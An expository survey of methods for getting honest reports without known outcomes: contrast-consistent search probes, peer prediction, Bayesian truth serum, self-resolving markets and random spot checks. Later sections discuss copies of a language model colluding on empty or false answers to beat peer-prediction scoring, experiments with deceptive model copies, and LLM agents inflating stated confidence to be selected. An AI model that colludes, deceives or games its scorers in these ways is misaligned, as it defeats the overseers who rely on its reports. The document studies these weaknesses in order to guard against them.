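Without outcomes, a scorer may have only a coherence loss and a confidence term to use. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) combines the two in a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). A language model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one trained to please them may make errors they can't detect. Burns and colleagues hoped to find the right answers instead in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text.

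For each yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, CCS creates one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". It runs the model on both and records the activations. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, to remove the effect of the word itself. Finally, it trains a probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. The probe gives a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ that the "No" text is true. Training adjusts the probe but not the language model, and uses no correct answers. It minimizes the average of

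(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is twice the squared distance to the nearest coherent pair. Burns and colleagues saw that a probe could make this loss zero by always answering 0.5, so they added a second term, the confidence loss. With it, the pair (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.25, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a loss of zero. They also interpret the confidence loss as a second law of logic, that every statement is either true or false. But that law is about truth, and giving a statement and its negation 0.5 each breaks no law of probability. If the evidence supports 0.7 and 0.3, reporting those numbers has a loss of 0.09, while reporting certainty in the wrong answer has a loss of zero.

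CCS worked fairly well, averaging 71.2 per cent accuracy across five models on ten sets of questions. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 per cent, after an adjustment that balanced their answers, and a probe trained on correct answers gave 83.7 per cent. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but CCS stayed above 80 per cent. The researchers caution that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prompt may have confused the model rather than misled it.

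### Many labelings reach zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss doesn't single out knowledge. Any rule that assigns yes or no to each question can reach the lowest possible loss, even one that assigns yes whenever the question has an even number of letters. If p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 when the rule gives yes, and the reverse when it gives no, each pair adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so the consistency and confidence losses are both zero. With twenty questions, more than a million different labelings reach this minimum.

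A second theorem covers probes that aren't completely certain. To reverse an answer, we replace both probabilities with 1 minus themselves, so 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7. These pairs add up to 1.1 and 0.9, so the consistency loss is 0.01 for both. The original confidence loss would change, because it rewards numbers near 0 but not numbers near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by taking the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.2 for both pairs. By reversing the answers to the right questions, we can turn any probe into one that gives any chosen set of answers with the same loss.

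The loss doesn't even distinguish the truth from its opposite. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever of the two labelings was more accurate. They suggest that questions about combinations of statements could identify the correct labeling without labeled data. That might distinguish the truth from its opposite, but not from another coherent set of opinions.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that their theorems don't show which probe the training will find. The proof that reports alone are not enough assumed that the forecaster could make any report. A CCS probe can't, because it computes its answers from one weighted sum of the activations. If truth is easy to read from the activations and the letter count isn't, training may produce a probe that tracks truth. Any success therefore depends on what the activations contain, not on the loss alone. *Self-Improvement as Coherence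 Optimization*, a 2026 paper, makes a related point about newer methods that use a model's own consistency.

The optimization uses no labels, but *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* calls the whole process semi-supervised because it starts from a model that has already learned from a large amount of text.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested what the probes find in practice by adding distractions to film reviews that a probe was supposed to classify as positive or negative. In one experiment they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Many of the CCS probes then detected the final word perfectly, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a probe that detected only the word would break the consistency rule. To satisfy the rule, the probe must favour "positive" after "Banana"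 and "negative" after "Shed", or the reverse, which is one of the arbitrary labelings from the first theorem.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One model trained to follow instructions showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. The researchers don't claim that the probes represent Alice's beliefs. A probe could get the same result by checking whether the last word of the text matches the word in her opinion.

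In a third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion about the text in question, but earlier examples showed that she gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. With the largest model, almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answers about companies, though they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the accurate ones only in their random starting values.

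One possible reply is to add more consistency rules. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to remove silly distractions like "Banana" but not the beliefs of simulated people, which can obey the same rules as the model's own knowledge. Burns has suggested that a model may contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could check them one by one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text.

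### How much the loss contributes

Several results suggest that the consistency loss contributes little to the method's accuracy. Burns and colleagues also applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most, to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations. This used no consistency rule and was 70.1 per cent accurate, against 71.2 for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also tend to give the same answers.

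Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested untrained probes with random weights. They averaged 75 per cent accuracy on some easy sets of questions, partly because the evaluation again used the better of the two labelings. He also trained a series of CCS probes, each in a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, and accuracy had fallen only slightly after twenty. On new questions, a CCS probe's loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss for answering 0.4 to everything. Its answers were still mostly right, so a low loss can't explain its accuracy in those cases.

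His results were partly positive, since a single CCS probe worked across several sets of questions. One of the method's creators replied that going from 75 to 95 per cent accuracy removes four fifths of the errors. He agreed that the direction isn't unique, but said this wouldn't matter if all twenty probes sorted statements into the same two groups.

The confidence loss does more than exclude 0.5. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term in turn and tested probes on five sets of questions where CCS works well. Average accuracy was between 81 and 100 per cent with the confidence loss alone, but between 60 and 70 with the consistency loss alone. Blocking the all-0.5 solution in other ways did not restore it. They attribute this to the confidence loss steering the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, because a probe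 can give extreme answers only if its weighted sums are large. That helps when truth is the most prominent difference between the two texts. On a set of questions about causes and effects, the most prominent difference was whether the answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and truth seemed to be the second most prominent.

### Later tests

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to stop prominent features from crowding out the truth by grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately, which improved accuracy in several settings. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) also tried this, but still concluded that no existing method is reliable.

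Tests on harder data covered CCS and a range of other methods. When a prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On politicians' statements, most methods tracked political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

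Another test mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and give the value judgements scores near the middle. Every method that used no labels for these tasks was about as confident about the value judgements as about the maths. A confidence loss would encourage this, but it can't be the whole explanation, because methods without one did the same. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and combining CCS with training on easy questions with known answers. Each approach helped in some tests but not consistently. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the correct answers.

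## Scoring forecasters against one another

A scorer who never sees the outcome can still compare one forecaster's report with another's. In peer prediction, he pays each forecaster according to how well her report predicts someone else's. Some schemes of this kind make honesty a forecaster's only best choice as long as the others are honest. The proof that reports alone are not enough still holds, because it concerns a score computed from one forecaster's own reports. A forecaster neither chooses nor sees the other person's report before giving her own, and what she knows affects what she expects it to be. To her it is an uncertain event, so it can take the place of the outcome, unless the forecasters choose their reports together.

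### Another report in place of the outcome

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; published in *Management Science* in 2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed the method for product reviews, academic refereeing and other cases where no outcome will settle who was right. Suppose two appraisers examine a painting that is equally likely to be genuine or fake. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so each expects the other to share her opinion with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

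The scorer asks each of them only whether the painting is genuine. He turns a "yes" into a forecast of 0.68 that the other appraiser will say yes, and a "no" into a forecast of 0.32. He then charges each appraiser the squared error of her forecast, using the other's actual answer as the outcome. If the other appraiser is honest, someone who thinks the painting is genuine expects these penalties:

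0.68 × 0.32² + 0.32 × 0.68² = 0.2176 if she says yes

0.68 × 0.68² + 0.32 × 0.32² = 0.3472 if she says no

Lying worsens her expected score by 0.1296, the square of the gap between 0.68 and 0.32. The incentive to be honest is much smaller when opinions are less reliable. If each appraiser were right only 60 per cent of the time, the two forecasts would be 0.52 and 0.48, and lying would worsen her expected score by 0.0016.

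Miller and colleagues prove that any strictly proper score can replace the squared error, provided that each opinion a person might hold leads her to a different forecast of the other person's opinion. If two opinions led to the same forecast, she would have no reason to report one rather than the other.

Paying people for agreeing is simpler than peer prediction, but it can punish honesty. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Customers have a good experience with 85 per cent of high-quality products and 45 per cent of low-quality ones. A customer who has a bad experience thinks there is a 54 per cent chance that the next customer will have a good one, so she would say "good" if the scorer paid her for agreement. Under peer prediction, the scorer turns her report into a probability that the next customer will report a good experience,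 which is 0.71 if she says "good" and 0.54 if she says "bad". Her expected logarithmic score is −0.69 if she honestly says "bad" and −0.75 if she says "good". She doesn't have to calculate any of this, but the scorer does, so he has to know the probabilities in advance.

### Agreement without information

If one appraiser is honest, the other does best by being honest too. Honesty by both is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only her own behaviour, but it isn't the only one. The table shows one appraiser's expected penalty for each combination of three strategies. A "reversed" appraiser says yes when she thinks the painting is a fake and no when she thinks it is genuine.

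| Her strategy | Other is honest | Other always says yes | Other is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.2176 | 0.2824 | 0.3472 |
| Always yes | 0.2824 | 0.1024 | 0.2824 |
| Reversed | 0.3472 | 0.2824 | 0.2176 |

In every column, her penalty is lowest when she does what the other appraiser does. If both always say yes, each one's penalty is 0.32² = 0.1024, less than half the penalty for honesty, and neither has to look at the painting. An appraiser who said no instead would get a penalty of 0.68² = 0.4624.

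Honesty can remain the best strategy even when some appraisers are dishonest. Suppose everyone who thinks the painting is genuine says yes, but so does a fraction m of those who think it is a fake. Someone who thinks it is a fake then expects the other appraiser to say yes with probability 0.32 + 0.68m. She does best to pick the forecast, 0.32 or 0.68, that is closer to this probability, so she should say no as long as it is below one half, which requires m to be below about 0.26. Above that, her best answer is yes, and the group may move towards always saying yes.

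In an experiment on the online labour market Mechanical Turk, people told the truth less often under peer prediction than when paid a flat fee. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) suggest in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that the extra equilibria may be part of the reason. They add that the task took little effort and that nobody had told the participants about the honest equilibrium, although a real surveyor would have.

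Some recent designs avoid the problem by assumption. In *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification*, Chen and Golab (2026) work out how large the rewards for siding with the majority should be relative to the penalties for opposing it. They assume that most people report what they have observed, and they don't consider collusion. Their payments don't rule out everyone ignoring their own evidence.

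### Fining unanimity

Kong and colleagues show that, when there are two possible signals, a scorer can usually choose the scoring rule and modify the payments so that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other. For example, suppose eleven appraisers examine the painting, and the scorer compares each with one of the others at random. He also fines an appraiser by adding 0.2 to her penalty whenever the other ten all give the same answer. She can't affect this fine, so honesty is still her best reply to honest colleagues. Ten honest appraisers are unanimous about 11 per cent of the time, which raises the expected penalty for honesty to 0.239. If everyone always says yes, the penalty is 0.302.

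The fine works only if each appraiser cares only about her own score. Suppose the appraisers share their penalties equally and agree that ten will say yes and one will say no. The ten avoid the fine because their colleagues are never unanimous. The dissenter's penalty is 0.662, but the average is 0.186, which is lower than if everyone were honest. The dissenter could lower her own penalty by saying yes, so the agreement isn't an equilibrium among selfish appraisers, but a group that cares about its total penalty would choose it.

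Changing the payments cannot fix this in general. A group's total score depends only on the group's reports, so the single-forecaster proof applies to the group as a whole. A group that always submits the highest-paying list of reports earns at least as much as it would by reporting honestly, and its members need no information to do so.

Kong and colleagues' result is also limited to cases where one signal is more common than the other. In the painting example, both opinions are equally common, so reversed reports have exactly the same statistics as honest ones. In the product example, good experiences are more common, and reversal isn't an equilibrium. If everyone else swapped "good" and "bad", a customer with a bad experience would expect the next person to say "good" with probability 0.46. The closer of the scorer's two forecasts is 0.54, which is attached to "bad", so she would do better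 to tell the truth.

### Bayesian truth serum

A scorer often doesn't know how people's opinions are related. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets around this by asking each person for two things: her own answer, and her prediction of how many people will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share of people who gave it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

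Suppose a very large number of appraisers examine the painting. Those who think it is genuine predict that 68 per cent will say yes, and those who think it is a fake predict 32 per cent. If it is genuine, 80 per cent actually say yes, while the average prediction is about 58 per cent, so "yes" scores 0.31. By the same calculation, "no" scores −0.62. If the painting is a fake, the two scores are swapped. An appraiser who thinks it is genuine is 80 per cent sure, so she expects to score 0.13 by saying yes and −0.43 by saying no.

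If everybody says yes and predicts that everybody will, the actual and predicted shares are equal and the score is zero. Honest answers therefore score higher than empty agreement on this part of the scheme. But the scorer must also give people a reason to predict carefully, so he subtracts a penalty for inaccurate predictions. At full weight, this penalty lowers the honest appraisers' scores by 0.13 on average, exactly what they gain from their answers. The scheme is then zero-sum, and an honest group scores no higher in total than a group that always says yes. If the penalty has a smaller weight, the honest group scores higher.

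*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) identifies two weaknesses of Prelec's original scheme. The scheme needs very many people, and Prelec proved only that honesty earns at least as much as the other equilibria, so honesty may tie with many of them. Later versions work with small groups, but most don't deal with the ties.

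### Why relabeling can't be ruled out

Kong and Schoenebeck then prove that a scorer who doesn't know how opinions are distributed can never remove all the ties. Suppose 65 per cent of diners in one city like a restaurant, 35 per cent of diners in another city like theirs, and the two populations are otherwise mirror images. If the diners in the first city are honest and those in the second swap "good" and "bad", both sets of reports will have the same statistics, so the scorer must give both groups the same average score.

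Suppose honesty pays A on average in the first city and B in the second. Swapping then pays A in the second city and, by the same argument, B in the first. For honesty to pay strictly more than swapping in both cities, A would have to be greater than B and B greater than A. The proof covers any scheme that computes payments from the reports alone, however many questions it asks each person, and any consistent relabeling of the possible answers. It does not apply to Kong and colleagues' repair, because their scorer knows the statistics beforehand.

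Kong and Schoenebeck's Disagreement Mechanism comes as close as this result allows. It rewards each person for agreeing with others, but rewards the group when people with different information make different predictions. In the painting example, honest appraisers predict that either 68 or 32 per cent of the others will say yes, depending on their own opinion. If half of those who think the painting is a fake say yes anyway, the two predictions become 84 and 66 per cent. If everyone says yes, both become 100 per cent. Discarding information can bring the predictions closer together but never moves them further apart, while relabeling leaves the distance unchanged.

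Among equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy, honesty therefore gives strictly higher scores than all the others except relabelings, which tie with it. When people use different strategies, another equilibrium may give slightly higher scores than honesty, but any advantage disappears as the group grows. Kong and Schoenebeck think relabeling is unlikely in practice because it would take extreme coordination. That seems right for strangers filling in a survey.

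### Markets that settle themselves

Prediction markets normally pay traders after the outcome is known. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that uses its own last forecast instead. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with some small probability. If the last forecast is r, someone who moved the market from q to q′ receives

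r ln(q′/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q′)/(1 − q))

This is the improvement in the logarithmic score, averaged as if r were the true probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.

The flat fee is there because a forecaster might mislead the person whose forecast settles her payment. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which she believes 0.49 but could pretend to believe 0.99. If the next forecaster knows almost nothing, believes her and closes the market at about 0.99, she scores −0.055, compared with −0.693 for an honest report. When many well-informed people forecast after her, before the market closes, their evidence outweighs her lie. The upper limit on her influence shrinks by a fixed proportion with each additional forecaster, and with enough of them honesty is strictly best as long as everyone else is honest. The result assumes that the forecasters start from the same prior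 beliefs, that everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative, and that their errors are independent given the truth.

Uninformative agreement is still an equilibrium, but it pays little. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast, so the market pays only the first forecaster and the few who receive the flat fee. Relabeling is also still an equilibrium. Srinivasan and colleagues found a much worse equilibrium in a variant that settles each payment against a forecast made a fixed, even number of steps later. The forecasters alternate between 0 and 1, so each appears to correct the one before, and all of them earn infinite payments. Settling every payment against the last forecast prevents this.

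A group that shares its earnings can still exploit the market. The payments add up to the improvement from the opening forecast to the last one scored. If an honest market opens at 0.5 and settles at 0.9, it pays out about 0.37. If the first forecaster says 1 and everyone repeats it, the market pays out ln 2, or about 0.69. She receives all of it and shares it with the group.

### Copies of one model

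Copies of a language model can coordinate on a false answer without exchanging a message, because they run the same computation. People who have never met would struggle to do this. If one copy reasons from the scoring rule that saying yes is the safe choice, the others are likely to reach the same conclusion. Training also changes all the copies together. The relevant test for two copies may therefore be whether both would gain by changing together, rather than whether one could gain while the other stayed the same, as with the two appraisers. In the table, that means comparing 0.2176 for honesty with 0.1024 for always saying yes.

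Training would not necessarily find the empty answer. If the training method adjusts each copy's answers while treating the other copy's as fixed, a model that starts out honest would not score higher by moving away from honest answers. But a habit shared by all the copies, such as a tendency to say yes when unsure, could take them past the tipping point of about 26 per cent.

Even when the copies are honest, their agreement may add little evidence that they are right. Suppose each appraiser is right about the painting 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they are right 94 per cent of the time when they agree (0.64/0.68). But two copies that always make the same mistakes always agree, so they are still right only 80 per cent of the time. A scorer who assumed the copies' errors were independent would be far too confident in their answers.

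*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question, and another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If the expert knows how the two appraisers behave, honest answers would score 0.066 on average, as would reversed answers, and always saying yes would score 0. The paper proves that if the models and the expert share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium scores higher.

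The condition about priors affects how copies score. Suppose every copy answers yes whenever the question has an even number of letters. An expert who has learned that the copies always agree, but hasn't noticed the rule, might give each answer a probability of 0.5 beforehand and 1 after seeing another copy's answer. Each copy would then score ln 2, about ten times as much as the honest appraisers. An expert who knew the rule would give the answer a probability of 1 beforehand, so each copy would score zero.

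The scoring worked well in experiments where most of the models were honest. Qiu and colleagues first trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then took answers from four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored the answers using an expert model about a sixtieth of the size. Training on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the direct judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers used the correct answers only to check the results.

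Small experts often did better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on the answer it reads, and a misleading answer makes its prediction worse than it would a strong expert's. In one comparison, the correlation between a model's score and whether its answer was correct was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Asking the larger model to judge the answers directly gave 0.24. Results also varied by subject, with average scores correlating with accuracy across topics at about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

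The theorems cover a model that deceives alone, not several that collude. When Qiu and colleagues instructed one of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B to deceive, using a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher. When two or three of the four were deceptive, the deceptive copies scored higher. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies mostly still scored higher, although the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. In other tests, the method worked with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from different families, so it doesn't simply reward similarity to the majority. But the deceptive copies were following instructions rather than trying to raise their scores, and the training used a fixed set of answers, so neither experiment gave the copies much opportunity to discover a shared strategy that scores higher than honesty.

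Networks that pay strangers to supply internet bandwidth or sensor readings have a similar problem, since one person can open several accounts and vouch for herself. Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure*, study schemes in which observers check a supplier's claims, such as testing her stated location by timing her replies. She can delay a reply to seem further away but can't seem closer, so the observers can establish where she is only if they surround her. If she also controls some of the observers, generally no scheme makes honesty her best choice. But if there is any chance that one observer will be honest regardless of the rewards, Milionis and colleagues can design a scheme whose only equilibrium is truthful. The network's owner could run that observer.

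## How much outside evidence is needed

In the network schemes, one observer who might be honest regardless of the rewards was enough to make everyone else truthful, because her observations depend on the facts and not on what the others say. Any data that the forecaster can't control could also make him truthful, even if they are scarce or unreliable. What the scorer can learn depends on his data, and the incentive is stronger the more often he checks reports against them.

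### What a given set of data can elicit

*Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) describes a regulator who has to rely on a drug company's own study, which the company could falsify without anyone noticing. The regulator wants to know the fraction θ of patients whom the drug helps. The company isn't certain of θ either, so its belief is a probability distribution over the possible fractions. The regulator will never observe θ, but she can treat one randomly chosen patient and pay the company according to the result.

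Let θ be the share of patients the drug helps, and let x be 1 if it helps one tested patient and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a company that states μ receives 1 − (μ − x)². It does best to state its average estimate of θ, because that is the probability it gives to a success. A single patient's result can't elicit anything more. Suppose one company is sure the drug helps half of all patients, and another thinks it is equally likely to help everyone or nobody. Both give a success a probability of 0.5, so under any payment rule based on one result, a given report has the same expected payment for both.

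Two trials can distinguish these companies. The first company assigns probability 0.25 to both patients recovering, and the second assigns 0.5. For any company, this probability is the average of θ². Subtracting the square of the average of θ gives the variance, which measures how uncertain the company is about θ. Two trials therefore elicit the mean and the variance, and a third adds the average of θ³. No finite number of trials can elicit the median of the company's belief, or the value of θ it thinks most likely.

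The general theorem applies to any kind of data. A belief about θ implies a probability for each result the scorer might observe. Payments tied to those results can elicit these probabilities and anything that follows from them, but nothing more about the belief. A report's expected payment is its average payment over the possible results, weighted by the forecaster's probabilities. If two beliefs imply the same probabilities, every report has the same expected payment under both, so no scheme can make different reports strictly best under the two beliefs. The scorer can elicit the probabilities by asking for them and applying a strictly proper score.

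Scoring reports alone is the case with no data, which is like running an experiment with only one possible result. Everyone gives that result probability 1, whatever their beliefs, so no payment can distinguish one belief from another.

A single observation can be enough to elicit an expert's whole probability distribution. Suppose an army wants an expert's belief about how many tanks the enemy has built. The tanks carry serial numbers from 1 up to the total, and the army will capture one at random. Azrieli and colleagues show that payments based on this one serial number can elicit the expert's whole distribution over the total, even though the number is poor evidence about the total itself. To elicit her probability that the total is at most 100, the army can use a quantity that is 1 if the serial number is 100 or lower, −100 if it is exactly 101, and 0 if it is higher. If the total is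 at most 100, this quantity is always 1. If the total is some larger number N, serial numbers up to 100 contribute 100/N to the quantity's average and the number 101 contributes −100/N, so the average is 0. The expert's expected value for the quantity is therefore her probability that the total is at most 100, and the same construction works for every other number.

### Checking a few questions at random

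Suppose a forecaster answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the scorer can find out only 20 of the outcomes. After she submits her reports, he draws 20 questions at random, gives her the Brier score on those, and gives her 0 on the rest. Let e be the probability that he checks a given question, here 0.02. The draw doesn't depend on her reports, so her expected score on each question is e times her expected Brier score. If she believes the probability is p but reports r, her expected score is worse by e(p − r)². This is positive for any e above zero when r differs from p, so the score is strictly proper.

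The scorer's source may also be unreliable. Suppose that it gives the wrong outcome with a known probability a, whatever the true outcome is. A forecaster who believes p then expects the source to say "yes" with probability a + (1 − 2a)p. With a = 0.1 and p = 0.9 this is 0.82, and under an ordinary Brier score 0.82 would be her best report. To correct for this, the scorer converts her report r into a + (1 − 2a)r before scoring it against what the source says. The forecast she would want him to score and the one he does score then differ by (1 − 2a)(p − r), so a false report costs her

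e(1 − 2a)²(p − r)²

The table gives this cost for someone who believes 0.9 and reports 0.5.

| Questions checked | Source never wrong | Wrong 10% of the time | Wrong 25% | Wrong 40% | Wrong 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.16 | 0.1024 | 0.04 | 0.0064 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.0102 | 0.004 | 0.0006 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.0032 | 0.0020 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | 0 |

Checking 2 per cent of the questions with a perfect source gives about the same incentive to report honestly as checking all of them with a source that is wrong 43 per cent of the time. The incentive disappears only when the source is wrong exactly half the time. It grows again as the error rate rises above half, because a source that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right.

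Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, correct for errors in a different way, which restores the full cost of a false report. If the source says z, the forecaster receives

((1 − a)S(r, z) − aS(r, 1 − z))/(1 − 2a)

This equals S(r, x), the score for the true outcome, when averaged over the source's errors, but the payments have to vary more. A report of 0.9 normally scores −0.01 if it rains and −0.81 if it doesn't. With a source that is wrong a quarter of the time, it scores 0.39 if the source says "rain" and −1.21 if it says "dry". A version of the formula allows for a source that misses events more often than it raises false alarms. It works unless the two error rates add up to 1, because the source is then equally likely to say "yes" whether or not the event happens.

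Both corrections assume that the scorer knows the error rates. When the scorer relies on other forecasters' reports, Liu and Chen estimate these rates from how often two or three reports agree. They still need one outside fact, whether "yes" or "no" is more often the true answer, because without it they couldn't tell honest reports from reversed ones.

A scorer who can check some outcomes may not need peer prediction. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that, under certain conditions, random checks require less checking alone than when combined with peer prediction. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that those conditions assume peer prediction contributes nothing.

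### When the incentive is too small

A strictly proper score may still have little effect on what people report. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told participants the probability that an urn was red and asked them to report it. A version of the Brier score then set their chance of winning $8. Someone told 0.8 had an 84 per cent chance of winning if she reported 0.8, 83 per cent if she reported 0.7, and 80 per cent if she reported 0.6. An error of ten percentage points therefore cost her 8 cents on average. If the experimenters had checked only 2 per cent of the urns, the same error would have cost her about a sixth of a cent.

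Even with every urn checked, many participants didn't report the number they had just been given. According to the working paper *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), more than 40 per cent of reports were false when the experimenters explained the incentives in detail, and only 15 per cent of participants were truthful throughout. The false reports leaned towards 0.5. Participants were most truthful when they weren't shown the incentives in numbers. Those numbers make hedging look attractive, because lowering a report from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the chance of winning by 15 points if the urn is blue and reduces it by only 5 points if the urn is red. A bigger prize would raise the cost of an error but wouldn't change that comparison.

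Other gains can also outweigh a small incentive for honesty. If a forecaster gains b elsewhere by moving her report a distance d from her belief, she does better to lie whenever b is greater than e(1 − 2a)²d². Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this for full checking with a reliable source in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. They study groups of AI agents in which a coordinator uses only the contributions from agents that state the most confidence. A slight exaggeration can move an agent over the cutoff and give it the whole benefit of selection, while adding only a tiny Brier penalty.

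In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, language models raised their stated confidence by 0.22 on average when they were rewarded only for being selected. Adding a Brier score reduced the increase to 0.07, but about half of the agents that could gain by crossing the cutoff still did so. Zhou and colleagues propose deducting the value of selection from the agent's reward, so that only the score influences the report. The coordinator must know that value accurately, so he couldn't use this remedy for an analyst whose client secretly rewards good news.

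Sparse checks also weaken the incentive to learn. When the chance of a check is 2 per cent, reading the weather chart in the earlier example raises the forecaster's expected Brier score by only 0.0032, instead of 0.16. If the effort of reading the chart outweighs that gain, she will skip it and report 0.5, which is her honest probability but gives no useful information.

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, ask which proper score rewards such effort most if every score must lie between 0 and 1. For a single question, the best choice is a score whose expected value under honest reporting, plotted against the forecaster's belief, forms a V with its lowest point at the belief she would hold without effort. In the weather example this is the zero-one score, under which the chart is worth 0.4 instead of 0.16. But the zero-one score only reveals which side of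 one half her belief is on. Mixing in a little of the Brier score makes it strictly proper, though the forecaster's incentive to report her exact belief will then be weak.

### Raising the stakes

The scorer can compensate for rare checks by dividing the score by e. If he checks 2 per cent of questions, he multiplies the Brier score by 50 on those questions, and a false report again raises the forecaster's average loss by (p − r)². A forecaster who reports 0.9 then loses nothing if the scorer doesn't check the question. If the scorer does check it, the forecaster loses 0.5 points if the event happened and 40.5 if it didn't.

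Zhou and colleagues tried this with a 10 per cent chance of checking each agent. The variance of the payments was 15 times as high as with full checking in one setting and 30 times as high in another. In just over half of the rounds, none of the six agents was checked. The higher variance wouldn't change the incentives of agents that care only about their average payment, but it would give a risk-averse forecaster a stronger reason to hedge than under full checking.

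The risk matters less over many questions. Suppose two forecasters each answer 1,000 unrelated questions, and 20 of each forecaster's answers, chosen at random, are checked against the outcomes. One gives every question 0.5, so her total Brier penalty is exactly 5. The other gives the likelier answer 0.9 each time, and that is its true probability. Her expected total is 1.8, and it reaches 5 only if at least 6 of the 20 likelier answers turn out wrong, which has a probability of about 1 per cent. Checking 20 outcomes will therefore usually distinguish the two forecasters, which no number of consistency checks could do.

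There may also be a limit on how much the scorer can penalize a forecaster. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) works out how much checking this limit requires. In its example, students who want high grades mark their own home exams from 0 to 1, and the teacher can retest some of them under supervision. If penalties have no limit, the teacher can retest a tiny fraction ε of the students and give each liar caught a grade of −2/ε.

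Suppose instead that the lowest possible grade is 0, and that a retest always reveals the true score. The teacher picks a cutoff, say 0.6. Anyone who claims 0.6 or less gets 0.6 without a retest. The teacher retests someone who claims a higher score t with probability (t − 0.6)/t, which is one third for a claim of 0.9. A liar who claims 0.9 gets 0.9 with probability two thirds and 0 otherwise. That averages 0.6, which she could have had without lying. The drawback is that weak students get better grades than they deserve. Meir and colleagues prove that no other scheme does better on both the number of retests and the inflation of grades, provided that honesty is always a best choice and honest students never lose marks. For scores distributed like those of the American SAT, retesting 20 per cent of students keeps the average inflation below 5 per cent.

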